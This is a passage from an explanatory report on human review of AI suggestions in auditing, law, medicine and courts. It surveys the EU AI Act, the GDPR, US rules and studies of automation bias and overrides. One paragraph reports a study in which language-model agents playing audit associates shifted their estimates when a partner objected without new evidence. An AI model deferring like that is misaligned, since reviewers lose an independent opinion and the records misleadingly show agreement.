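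Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that testing each oversight arrangement empirically could be the "gold standard", but they expect little willingness to bear the cost. As a compromise, they want the technical standards that will support the Act to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI. Providers, and ideally deployers, would then have to keep up with that research.

### When the duties start, and whether they cover audit tools

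None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. A system on the market before the relevant date must comply only if its design later changes significantly, but systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design stays the same. According to *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether the human check behind a tool is real.

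Auditing is not on the list of high-risk uses in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*. The list includes tools that assess people's creditworthiness, but not companies', and it exempts tools that detect financial fraud. The 1,000-contract tool would almost certainly fall outside it. However, the list includes tools that monitor and evaluate workers' performance. If an audit firm's platform scored how well juniors reviewed suggestions, and managers used the scores in promotion decisions, that function might be high-risk even if the contract tool was not.

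The other professions are only partly covered. The list includes tools that evaluate students' learning outcomes, triage emergency patients, or help judges research and apply the law. It generally does not include the same legal software when a law firm uses it. Most diagnostic tools are instead covered through the product laws, when they are medical devices that need an outside assessment, so the later date applies to them.

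A tool for a listed use can still avoid high-risk status if it poses no significant risk, for example because it does not "materially influence the outcome" of a decision, according to Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026). The provider of a tool that only makes suggestions could therefore argue that the reviewer makes the decision. Under the Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, however, the exception is narrow. The law firm Cuatrecasas writes that a system that produces a specific recommendation does not count as merely preparatory, and that one that profiles individuals is always high-risk. In one example from the European Commission, a tool that recommends candidates to employers does not qualify for the exception, because its recommendations directly affect which candidates the employers see.

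The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) acknowledges that these guidelines do not bind the courts. Providers also assess for themselves whether the exception applies, and no authority checks their assessment before the sale. Laux and Ruschemeier see a gap in this arrangement. A provider may honestly intend a tool to support human judgement, but if reviewers nearly always accept its suggestions, those suggestions become the decisions in practice, and the duties meant to counter automation bias never apply.

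One lighter duty does apply to audit firms in the EU. Article 4 of the AI Act originally required every provider and deployer of AI, whatever the system's level of risk, to ensure that staff had sufficient AI literacy. Since the Omnibus, they need only take measures to support the development of that literacy. An audit firm that trains its staff in a tool's weaknesses probably complies, even if the staff later miss the tool's errors.

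### When a decision is "solely" automated

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation or made with the person's consent.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a token reviewer. European data protection authorities tried to prevent this in their 2018 guidelines, which say that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. An employee who routinely applies the machine's result without any real influence on it does not count. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) likewise argues that a person who rubber-stamps outputs provides no meaningful oversight,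 even when formally part of the decision. It argues that well-organised supervision under Article 14 of the AI Act, by someone who monitors the system and can intervene, might protect people better than a nominal decision-maker.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in its *SCHUFA* ruling of December 2023. SCHUFA is a German credit agency that calculates the probability that a person will repay a debt. A bank refused a woman a loan after receiving her score, and she asked SCHUFA how it had produced the score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied information and the bank made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when the lender "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise, the court reasoned, the applicant would lack protection, because the bank would be the only decision-maker but only the agency could explain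 the score.

This ruling matters to anyone who signs off AI suggestions, because the court looked at the whole process, not only the last person in it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that an organisation could comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act and still make a solely automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR. The score could determine the result even if the reviewer had full power to disagree and knew all about automation bias.

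The court did not say how strong the influence must be, and an acceptance rate alone can't show how strong it is. Loan officers who follow 98 per cent of scores may be deferring to the tool, or they may have checked the scores and found them good. It would help to know how often the officers departed from scores that turned out to be misleading.

Article 22 rarely applies to an audit, because an opinion on a company's accounts is not a decision about an individual. The court's reasoning is still a useful comparison. If a team accepts a tool's low risk rating for revenue almost automatically and cuts its testing to match, the tool's rating has largely determined how much testing is done, whoever's name is on the plan.

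Britain has rewritten its version of the rule. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. The Act does not list the features of meaningful involvement, but ministers can specify by regulation what does and does not qualify.

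The same Act relaxes the limits on solely automated decisions. Organisations may generally use them if they tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records. In most cases, the test of meaningful human involvement therefore determines which safeguards a person receives, not whether the organisation may automate the decision. An organisation that wrongly counts a hurried click as meaningful involvement may deny the person a proper review.

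### Clinicians and the basis of a recommendation

American medical law makes the reviewer's information the central question. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, which can include software. In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress excluded some software that gives recommendations to health professionals. To qualify, the software must meet four conditions:

1. It does not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment.
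2. It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that he or she need not rely primarily on it.

A tool can meet the fourth condition if it recommends a drug and shows the guideline, the patient's test results and the reasoning that connects them, but one that shows only a risk score from an unexplained model probably cannot. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022) treats tools for time-critical decisions as outside the exclusion and cites automation bias, which it says is more likely when a user is short of time or sees a single answer. The agency's January 2026 revision is more lenient about single recommendations where only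 one option is clinically appropriate.

Whether the software is a regulated device depends on what it is intended to enable, so it does not become one if a doctor never opens the explanation. The legislation loosens control over the tool when independent review is possible, but does not require developers to measure whether clinicians carry out that review.

Seeing the basis of a recommendation can also require more than an explanation. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (Gitau, 2026) discusses tools that classify bone marrow cells to help diagnose multiple myeloma, a blood cancer. A tool might calculate a 52 per cent probability that a cell is a plasma cell, which counts towards the diagnosis, and a 48 per cent probability that it is something else. If the tool displays only "plasma cell", the pathologist cannot see that the probabilities were nearly equal. A picture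 showing which part of the cell influenced the result would not reveal that either. Such a tool would fail the first American condition because it analyses images, as would the tool that reads chest scans.

### Lawyers and the duty to verify

A lawyer's duty to check AI output comes mostly from older duties of competence, honesty to the court and supervision. The American Bar Association, whose model rules most states follow closely, applied these duties to generative AI in *Formal Opinion 512* (2024). Under the opinion, a lawyer must understand an AI tool's capabilities and limits well enough to use it competently, and must give its output "an appropriate degree of independent verification or review". Managers must set policies on the use of such tools and make sure staff follow them. The opinion is advisory, but state regulators and courts can draw on it.

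How much a lawyer must verify AI output depends on the tool and the task. Before filing a document in court, the lawyer must check its citations and correct any mistakes, because false authorities mislead the judge. England's High Court held in *Ayinde* (2025) that lawyers who research with AI must check the results against authoritative sources. An AI-generated list of ideas for a negotiation needs less verification, since the lawyer will judge each idea on its merits anyway.

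The American opinion also considers a tool that summarises a large number of long contracts. A lawyer who has tested it by comparing its summaries of a smaller set with the contracts themselves may not need to read all the rest. This resembles the FRC's contract example, except that the lawyer may have tested the tool on the client's own contracts rather than other companies'. A sample of the client's own contracts is better evidence about the documents at hand, provided it is large enough to include the unusual ones.

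### How the regimes compare

| Regime | Competence | Authority to disagree | Time | Information | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (high-risk systems) | Necessary competence and training | Power to disregard, override or stop | Not mentioned, though "support" may include it | The system's limits and help with interpreting output | System logs for six months or more |
| GDPR Article 22, with the 2018 guidelines | Enough to change the decision | Required | Not mentioned | All relevant data | Degree of human involvement, in the impact assessment |
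| British Act of 2025 | Not specified | Implied by "meaningful" | Not specified | Extent of profiling relevant to the test | Not specified |
| US clinical software rule | Assumes a health professional | Professional must not have to rely primarily on the tool | Guidance excludes time-critical uses | Basis of each recommendation | No record of review |
| American lawyers' rules | Reasonable understanding of the tool | Lawyer's own judgement | Not specified | Sources, for anything filed in court | No specific record |
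| International auditing standards | Suitable team | Partner decides | Enough for the audit as a whole | Sufficient appropriate evidence | Working papers |

Time is the most neglected of the five, even though a reviewer who has the other four can do little in three seconds. The auditing standard ISA 220 requires the partner to determine that the team has enough time for the audit as a whole, but not for reviewing any particular tool's output. Records are nearly as neglected. A regulator can usually establish that an organisation had a reviewer with the right to disagree, but may find no evidence of how the reviewer used that right.

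### Green's case against relying on human oversight

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, argues that such rules can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies that restrict solely automated decisions, protect officials' discretion or require meaningful human input. His argument runs roughly as follows:

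1. Governments use algorithms in important decisions despite known risks of error and unfairness, and rely on human oversight to control those risks.
2. The evidence suggests that people cannot reliably perform the oversight expected of them.
3. The policies therefore leave much of the risk in place.
4. They nevertheless make the tools look safe, which helps agencies to adopt tools that they would otherwise have to justify more fully or abandon.
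5. When something goes wrong, the policies direct blame at the front-line reviewer and away from the agency and the vendor.

The first premise fits auditing only partly. Audit firms test their tools before release and usually have other evidence about the same figures, so the reviewer is one control among several. But firms' usual public assurance that a human remains responsible sounds much like the policies Green criticises.

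Much depends on the second premise, which critics have also raised against the AI Act. *An Analysis of the New EU AI Act* (2025) objects that Article 14 assumes people can oversee algorithms effectively, although research has found that they often do it badly. One reply is that the tasks differ. Much of Green's evidence concerns risk scores, such as predictions that a defendant will reoffend, which, like other ratings, are hard to check. The premise is less persuasive for extracted dates and case citations. For flags, its strength depends on whether the reviewer looks beyond the marked items.

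Defenders of oversight can also accept the second premise and argue that an imperfect check is better than none, but this is true only if nobody relaxes another control because of it. Suppose a tool makes 100 errors and a reviewer catches 30, so 70 get through. If the organisation then accepts a cheaper tool that makes 150 errors because it has a reviewer, and the reviewer again catches 30 per cent, 105 get through. That is more than the 100 that would get through with the first tool and no reviewer.

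The FRC's board-minutes example allows a trade of this kind. It seems safe enough if the auditor reads the minutes, but unsafe if they skim them to confirm a summary that already looks right.

The fourth premise is harder to test, since nobody can observe which tools agencies would have rejected without an oversight policy, but some examples support it. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score at sentencing, partly because the judge kept discretion and received written warnings about the score's limits. The American clinical rule goes further and exempts some software from FDA regulation because a clinician can review the basis for its recommendations. In both cases, acceptance of the tool depended on an expected human check whose quality the court and Congress did not measure, though this doesn't show that the tools were bad.

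On the fifth premise, responsibility need not stop with the reviewer. The AI Act places duties on the provider and the deployer, and ISQM 1 makes the audit firm answerable for its systems. But if a firm's file shows that a junior accepted the tool's suggestion and contains little about the tool's performance, the junior's mistake will be much easier to find than the firm's.

In *Institutionalised Distrust and Human Oversight of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Johann Laux accepts that reviewers may lack competence or have bad incentives, and argues that institutions should plan for this. Democracies already plan for the same problems in officials, through fixed terms, divided powers and courts. He proposes six principles for AI oversight: justification, periodic mandates, collective decisions, limited competence of institutions, justiciability and accountability, and transparency. He also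 distinguishes reviewers whose agreement is necessary for a decision from those who correct decisions afterwards, because they need different safeguards.

In an audit firm, these principles might mean that reviewers give reasons for accepting important ratings, no reviewer stays on one tool's output for years, and someone outside the team can examine a sample of decisions. These measures would address some of Green's concerns about accountability and leave better evidence when a reviewer failed, but they would not necessarily improve the reviews. Two people who see the same confident suggestion may make the same mistake, and a reviewer can write a plausible reason for a rating they never questioned.

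Green's remedy, like Laux's, is institutional, so the two are closer than they first appear. Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, produce evidence that its proposed form of oversight works, and submit both the justification and the evidence to public review before adopting the tool. Laux and Ruschemeier read Article 14 as requiring oversight to be effective in practice, which would bring the AI Act some way towards this. However, none of the regimes in the table expressly requires an organisation to show how many errors its reviewers catch before it relies on them.

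## How professionals accept, adjust or override a suggestion

Most of these regimes give the reviewer the power to disagree with a tool but do not specify how to use that power. Experiments with auditors and records of decisions in courts and companies suggest that professionals sometimes follow a tool too readily and sometimes discount it when it is right. Their overrides also worsen the result surprisingly often.

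### The norm and the decision

Under the adjust-or-override norm, a professional may accept, change or reject a suggestion for any reason that professional standards allow. The result is the professional's own judgement, even when it matches the tool's suggestion. The norm does not presume that the tool is right, so an auditor who accepts a low risk rating for revenue must justify that decision as fully as one who raises the rating to high.

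In principle, the reviewer sees the suggestion, forms their own view, compares the two, decides whether to accept, change or reject the suggestion, and records the result. Busy reviewers can easily skip forming their own view, which leaves them nothing to compare the suggestion with. If the tool rates revenue risk as moderate, a reviewer who has already judged it to be high will notice the difference, but one with no prior view can only ask whether "moderate" looks reasonable, and for most companies it does.

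In *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment*, Huang, Xiao and Wang (2026) propose a stricter order for accountants. The accountant records an independent estimate, then sees the tool's output with links to its sources, verifies that output and documents a conclusion. They have not tested whether this order improves judgements, and they note that a mistaken first estimate can distort the later steps.

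Reviewers can also argue with tools built on language models. Wang (2026), in *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, tested whether objections change a model's estimates. Models played a senior associate on an audit and estimated balances such as an allowance for doubtful accounts, which the client had recorded at $850,000 and the audit team expected to be about $1.9 million to $2 million. Someone then told the model that its estimate was too high or too low, without offering new evidence. Across twelve model settings, the estimates moved when the objection came from the engagement partner, a colleague or a reviewer at another firm. In most settings, they did not move when it came from the client's finance chief.

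The client had reassuringly little influence, but the other results are a problem for review. If a partner objects to a rating and the tool then agrees with them, the partner has not gained a second opinion. The file may show that the auditor and the tool agreed, even though the auditor supplied the answer.

### Why accepting is easier than overriding

The norm treats accepting and overriding a suggestion alike, but in practice accepting may take one click, while overriding often requires a written reason and sometimes a superior's approval. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) describes a partial example from pretrial release decisions in a large American city. An algorithm scores each defendant's risk of missing court or being arrested again, and recommends release or detention. The court's pretrial officers can recommend overriding the algorithm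 only in specific situations and with a supervisor's approval, but the judges, who make the decision, may override it for any reason.

Having to write down a reason makes the reviewer think and gives a second reviewer something to examine. But if only overrides require a reason, the reviewer has a small incentive to accept the suggestion when the case is doubtful and time is short. The file will also contain more explanation for overrides than for accepted suggestions, even though the reviewer may have accepted some without checking them.

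The second asymmetry concerns blame. Someone who overrides a correct suggestion is visibly and personally responsible for the mistake, whereas someone who accepts a wrong one can blame the tool. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 per cent in marginal cases. Albright's explanation is that a recommendation may make a mistake less damaging for the judge, as well as inform the judge's prediction.

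Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that just before an election, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their decisions returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed. The judges may have wanted to be able to point to the algorithm if criticised, or simply to look tough, since detention served both purposes.

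In an audit, the direction of the override probably matters too. An auditor who raises the tool's risk rating creates more work for a team with a fixed budget. An auditor who lowers it saves work but looks careless if a misstatement later emerges. Accepting the rating avoids having to justify either the extra work or the lower rating, whatever the legal position of someone who overrides.

The third asymmetry is anchoring, the tendency for a final answer to stay close to the first figure a person sees. Suppose a tool proposes a £10 million allowance for bad debts, and an auditor working alone would have arrived at £16 million. The final figure can be written as

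final figure = tool's figure + k × (own figure − tool's figure)

where k is 0 if the auditor simply accepts and 1 if the auditor ignores the tool. With k at one half, the auditor settles on £13 million. The file then shows a £3 million adjustment, which looks like independent judgement, but if £16 million was right, half the error remains.

Moving only part of the way can be reasonable. If the two estimates are equally reliable and their errors are unrelated, the average will usually be more accurate than either. But if the auditor never made a separate estimate, there is nothing to average, and £13 million is only a slightly adjusted version of the tool's figure.

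A similar effect appeared in audit files before AI tools arrived. *Mitigating Workpaper Default Effects That Impair Auditors’ Risk Assessment Accuracy* cites research by Bonner, Majors and Ritter on working papers already filled in with last year's evidence and ratings. When a risk has changed, auditors who receive these papers are more likely to keep the old rating than auditors who start with a blank form and look up last year's work in a separate file. Firms probably like filled-in papers because they standardise the work. A rating that an AI tool has filled in may well have the same effect, though the research did not test that.

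### Auditors who discount an AI system's evidence

The best-known auditing experiment, *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022), found that reviewers leaned away from the tool, the reverse of what the discussion so far suggests. It used the audit of a fictional bank to test for algorithm aversion, psychologists' term for the tendency to give advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person.

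The task concerned the bank's allowance for loan losses, its estimate of how much borrowers will fail to repay. When the property securing the loans is worth more, the allowance is smaller and the bank's profit is higher. The audit firm's own figures indicated that the bank might be overstating its earnings by $28 million. There was also a hint of bias, because the bank had used only the two most favourable to itself of the three property price indices the firm consulted. The bank's managers preferred to make no adjustment, and each auditor then proposed one.

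An earlier version of the study, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, gives the design and figures in detail. The participants were 170 audit seniors from Big Four firms, with about four years' experience on average. Some learned that the firm's evidence came from its human valuation specialists, and others that the same evidence came from its AI system. The study also varied how the bank had updated its property values, either by applying market data uniformly (more structured) or by relying on loan officers' judgement (less structured). The bank's values were the same in both versions.

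| Source of the firm's evidence | Mean adjustment, more structured process ($m) | Mean adjustment, less structured process ($m) |
|---|---|---|
| Human specialists | 19.81 | 22.13 |
| AI system | 11.20 | 19.94 |

When the bank's process was less structured, the source of the evidence made no significant difference to the adjustments auditors proposed. When it was more structured, auditors with the AI system's evidence asked the bank to correct 40 per cent of the possible $28 million overstatement, compared with 71 per cent for those with the human specialists' evidence.

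Further analysis suggested how this happened. Auditors had a higher opinion of the bank's evidence when its process was structured, whichever source their own firm had used. But only those weighing it against the AI system's evidence made a smaller adjustment as a result. They did not seem to think the system lacked their firm's approval, since both groups mostly agreed that their firm regarded its source as credible.

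The auditors who discounted the machine were less sceptical of the client, because identical evidence should carry the same weight and the bank's choice of indices was a reason to lean towards the firm's figures. The experiment has no correct adjustment for comparison, so in theory the auditors might have trusted the human specialists too much. A reviewer can distrust the tool and still fall short on professional scepticism, because the alternative to the tool's figure is often management's figure.

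The result is also somewhat fragile. The researchers excluded 29 people who wrongly answered questions about the case, and the combined effect of source and structure is no longer statistically significant if all 199 responses are kept. Only 4 per cent of the participants had used AI systems on an audit. Auditors who now work on platforms with many AI agents may react differently, though it is hard to guess in which direction.

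Part of the reaction may depend on how much control auditors feel they have. *Control issues* (Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues, 2024) examined whether auditors rely more on an AI system when they supply some of its input. According to Huang and colleagues' summary, the effect depended on the auditor's external locus of control, the degree to which a person believes that outside forces, rather than their own actions, determine events. Asking auditors to enter a few assumptions is therefore unlikely to change everyone's reliance in the same way.

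Auditors may also respond differently to a tool they helped to build. NC State describes an experiment by Li, Gold, Brazel and Leiby in which a data-analysis test flagged a warning sign of fraud. Auditors who had inherited the test were less likely to follow up sceptically than those who had helped to develop it. Most auditors inherit their tools, because central teams build them. Gies Business (2025) reports a study by Ulla and Commerford, which found that the way a firm describes its AI's ability to adapt also influences how far people trust and rely on it.

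### A threat to professional pride

*What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?* (Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that experienced auditors may think less of advice that relies heavily on AI in order to protect their self-regard. Audit firms now praise digital skills, which many of these auditors consider their weakest, and such advice may remind them of this.

The researchers ran two experiments with highly experienced auditors. The auditors ranked their professional skills, then wrote about the importance of either their strongest or their weakest skill. They then worked on what seemed to be a separate task, in which a client had proposed a discount rate for valuing an asset. A discount rate converts future income into its value today, so a small change in the rate can greatly change the valuation. For example, £1 million due in ten years is worth about £386,000 today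 at 10 per cent and £463,000 at 8 per cent.

A valuation specialist told every participant that the client's rate was aggressive. Only the specialist's reliance on AI varied; the qualifications and conclusion stayed the same. When the specialist had relied heavily on AI, auditors who had written about their weakest skills gave the advice less weight and considered the specialist less competent. This difference disappeared among auditors who had written about their strongest skills.

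That comparison alone can't show whether one exercise had raised reliance or the other had lowered it. The second experiment therefore added a neutral group, whose members wrote about their commute, according to Moone's *Study* (2026), the University of Illinois's account of the work. Auditors who had written about their strengths gave the AI-based advice more weight than the neutral group did, so writing about strengths had itself raised reliance. Moone adds that the team recruited through several major audit firms in the Netherlands and collected the answers in person, on paper, to prevent distractions.

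As in the bank experiment, the auditors who discounted the advice accepted more of management's aggressive estimate. But the specialist was right in every version, so relying more on the advice was always an improvement. An exercise that makes auditors more receptive to good advice might make them equally receptive to bad advice. A firm would need to test the exercise with some wrong suggestions before concluding that it improves judgement.

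The same limit applies to the bank experiment. Both studies show that auditors can rely too little on sound evidence, and neither contradicts the research on automation bias. In both experiments, accepting the AI-based evidence meant confronting a client, whereas accepting a tool's low risk rating, or leaving an unflagged contract unread, means less work. Auditors might well resist the first kind of output and welcome the second, which could reconcile these findings with automation bias, but neither experiment compared the two kinds.

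### Judges who depart from a risk score

To tell whether professionals were right to disagree with a tool, researchers need many decisions with observable outcomes, not just the rate of disagreement. Such decisions are easier to find in bail courts than in audits. Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges overrode the algorithm in 18 per cent of cases. They released 54 per cent of the defendants it recommended detaining, and detained 12 per cent of those it recommended releasing.

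The algorithm still influenced them. At the score where its recommendation switched from release to detention, the release rate dropped by nearly 14 percentage points.

The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because comparing misconduct rates alone would be unfair to lenient judges, who release more people and so have more chances to be wrong. Suppose a judge releases 80 of 100 defendants, and 16 of them (20 per cent) miss court or are arrested again. If the 80 defendants with the lowest risk scores would have produced only 14 such cases (17.5 per cent), the judge's discretion has added 2.5 percentage points to the misconduct rate. A judge who ranked defendants as the algorithm did would match its misconduct rate, however many people the judge released.

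Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released. But defendants in this court were assigned to judges almost at random, so different judges saw similar groups of people. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score. The researchers used the differences between judges to estimate how much misconduct there would have been if everyone below that score had been released.

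Ninety per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70 per cent did no better than they would have by overriding at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. The remaining 10 per cent did better than the algorithm, which is the study's main evidence that a person and a tool together can beat the tool alone.

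One objection is that judges may care about things other than misconduct. But in this city the law required them to consider only misconduct, and the results were similar across types of misconduct and groups of defendants. A judge with other aims might be following their conscience and still be failing at the task the law set.

The better judges had similar years of experience to the rest, overrode the algorithm at similar rates and did so for similar-looking defendants, so a manager would have struggled to tell them apart. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing the case of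 another defendant who had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on pretrial release.

Even with about 600 cases per judge on average, the estimates were too imprecise to reliably measure each judge's performance. An audit firm trying to learn which of its managers override risk ratings well would usually have far fewer cases, and no outcome as clear as an arrest.

### Forecasters who adjust a sales forecast

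Company forecasters get much better feedback than judges, because they eventually see actual sales for every product. Software produces a forecast, and the forecaster may change it, for example to account for an upcoming promotion that the software left out. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, examined more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies in Britain. On average the companies adjusted 75 per cent of them, and a food manufacturer adjusted 91 per cent.

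Many of the changes were tiny, as though the forecasters wanted to show that they were still doing their job. These small changes made little difference and sometimes reduced accuracy. Large ones tended to help, and Fildes and Goodwin suggest this is because a large adjustment "takes some nerve", so people make one only when they have good information. Fear of a visible mistake may therefore be partly useful, since it discourages people from overriding without good reason. It can also discourage justified overrides, which would not appear in a record of the changes people made.

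The direction of an adjustment also mattered. At the three non-retail companies, more than a third of upward adjustments were in the wrong direction. For example, if the software forecasts 600 sales and the company sells 580, raising the forecast to 650 increases the error. The most likely cause seemed to be over-optimism. Overall, adjustments at these companies reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 percentage points. If the companies had allowed only downward adjustments, the reduction would have been more than 20 points.

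The retailer's adjustments looked far worse, with upward adjustments raising the average error from 32 to 65 per cent, but its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, which was not what the software was estimating. Similarly, an auditor who raises a risk rating from moderate to high may believe that the risk is high, or may believe that it is moderate and want extra testing as a precaution. Unless the auditor records the reason in the file, nobody can judge whether the override was a good one. Fildes and Goodwin found that 69 per cent of companies in a survey claimed to record the reasons for adjustments, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

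The fuller journal analysis, *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009), confirmed that adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of the four companies. *Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) combined a larger set of about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that adjustments typically helped for only just over half of the products. It found little evidence that forecasters made good use of relevant information the software lacked, which is the usual reason for letting people adjust forecasts. Forecasters seemed to respond more to irrelevant or weak cues.

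These findings probably apply best to risk ratings, which also involve making a prediction or weighing many factors. An auditor who uses a later amendment to correct an extracted date has the kind of information that makes an override worthwhile.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

The override rate, the share of suggestions a reviewer rejects, is a poor measure of diligence because it doesn't show whether the rejected suggestions were wrong. Suppose a tool makes 1,000 suggestions, 50 of them wrong, and two reviewers each override 50, a rate of 5 per cent. Assume that overriding a wrong suggestion always corrects it and overriding a right one always introduces an error. If one reviewer overrides the 50 wrong suggestions, no errors remain, but if the other overrides 50 right ones, there are 100 errors.

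| | First reviewer | Second reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Suggestions overridden | 50 | 50 |
| Errors corrected | 40 | 5 |
| Right answers spoiled | 10 | 45 |
| Tool's errors left in place | 10 | 45 |
| Total errors after review | 20 | 90 |

The first reviewer reduces the errors from 50 to 20. The second raises them to 90, so the firm would have done better to accept every suggestion unread. The general formula is

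errors after review = tool's errors − errors corrected + right answers spoiled

and under these assumptions a reviewer improves the result only if more than half of his or her overrides are justified.

The second reviewer does better than chance but still does harm, because 95 per cent of the suggestions were right to begin with. Fifty random overrides would catch 2.5 of the tool's errors on average, half as many as this reviewer catches, and would leave 95 errors in total. The more accurate the tool, the better a reviewer must be at spotting its mistakes before any given override is likely to help.

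Both reviewers also override as many suggestions as the tool got wrong. A manager who knew from the tool's certification that it errs 5 per cent of the time might be reassured by both override rates. A very low rate deserves a closer look, since a reviewer who overrides nothing leaves all the tool's errors in place, but a higher rate could come from either reviewer.

Someone has to redo part of the work to tell the two reviewers apart. A manager who independently rechecked ten overrides from each would find about eight of the first reviewer's justified and about one of the second's. The manager would also have to sample the 950 suggestions each reviewer accepted, among which the first missed 10 errors and the second missed 45. This is tedious but possible when the suggestions are dates, whereas rechecking a risk rating only produces a second opinion.

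The totals also count every error equally, although a missed contract usually matters more to an audit firm than a needless flag. If a firm responded by setting a minimum override rate, its reviewers could meet it by making small, pointless changes like those Fildes and Goodwin found in the sales forecasts.

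## Why reviewers miss the tool's errors

A reviewer can leave most of a tool's errors in place without being careless. Checking takes time, most suggestions are right, and some errors look correct to anyone without the relevant knowledge. Experiments that varied several of these causes suggest that even a fairly sensible reviewer can let many errors through.

### Wrong suggestions and missing ones

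Psychologists divide automation bias into two kinds of error. A reviewer makes an error of commission by acting on a wrong suggestion, and an error of omission by overlooking something the tool did not flag, such as the ten higher-risk contracts it left unmarked.

The distinction between missing what a tool fails to flag and following its wrong advice comes from aviation research. In the late 1990s the psychologists Linda Skitka and Kathleen Mosier studied people in flight simulators with an automated aid that was usually, but not always, right. In one experiment, participants without the aid monitored the instruments better than those who had it. Participants with the aid missed events that it failed to announce, and followed its instructions even when reliable instruments contradicted them.

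Skitka and Mosier saw the bias mainly as a mental shortcut, in which people rely on the aid instead of gathering information themselves. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey's 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, gave attention a larger role. When people have several things to do, they shift their attention away from whatever the machine seems to be handling. This easily explains omissions, and it also explains some commissions, because a person can look at a contradicting instrument without taking in what it shows. An auditor may likewise open the contract, glance at the clause without taking in the date, and honestly record having checked it.

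How many items a reviewer misses depends partly on how readily the tool flags them. In *Comparing Zealous and Restrained AI Recommendations in a Real-World Human-AI Collaboration Task* (2024), 78 professional annotators marked video for anonymisation. One group used a "zealous" tool, which missed fewer items but made more false marks than the "restrained" tool a second group used. A third group worked without AI. Annotators with the zealous tool finished sooner and found more of the items that needed marking, apparently because deleting a needless mark was easier than noticing a missing one. The result may not carry over fully to auditing, where clearing a needless flag can mean reading a whole contract.

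### When rejecting a suggestion takes more work

In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested whether the extra effort of overriding a suggestion affects how often people do it. They gave 2,784 online workers a task much like checking an extracted date. Each worker saw tables from company reports, along with a greenhouse-gas figure that an AI had supposedly read from each table. The researchers had actually chosen the figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Half the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to enter the right one.

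Workers who had to enter the right figure accepted more of the tool's wrong figures but rejected fewer of its right ones, so their overall accuracy was no worse (68 per cent, against 66 per cent for the other group). They may have rejected fewer right figures because some of them looked for a correction and found that the tool's figure was already correct.

A firm that tracked only overall accuracy would conclude that the extra step did no harm. But an auditor who wrongly rejects a date will probably discover the mistake when looking for the right one, whereas a wrong date that the auditor accepts goes into the accounts.

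Some workers saw three correct suggestions first and others saw three wrong ones, but this made no clear difference to how they treated the next seven. A bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers did not clearly help either, though it was only 75 pence. Workers who had expressed more favourable views of AI beforehand accepted more wrong figures. The researchers could not assign those views at random, so something else about these workers may explain the difference.

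The type of error mattered far more. Workers caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, and about 77 per cent of figures taken from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31 per cent of errors that they could not spot without understanding the task's rules, such as which emissions count. They spent about as long on wrong suggestions as on right ones, so they did not seem to look more closely at the harder errors.

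In an audit, an error of this third type might be giving the date a lease was signed as its start date, when under the accounting rule the lease starts at the handover of the keys. A reviewer who doesn't know the rule will see that the tool's date matches the signature page and move on, and checking that match more carefully would not reveal the error.

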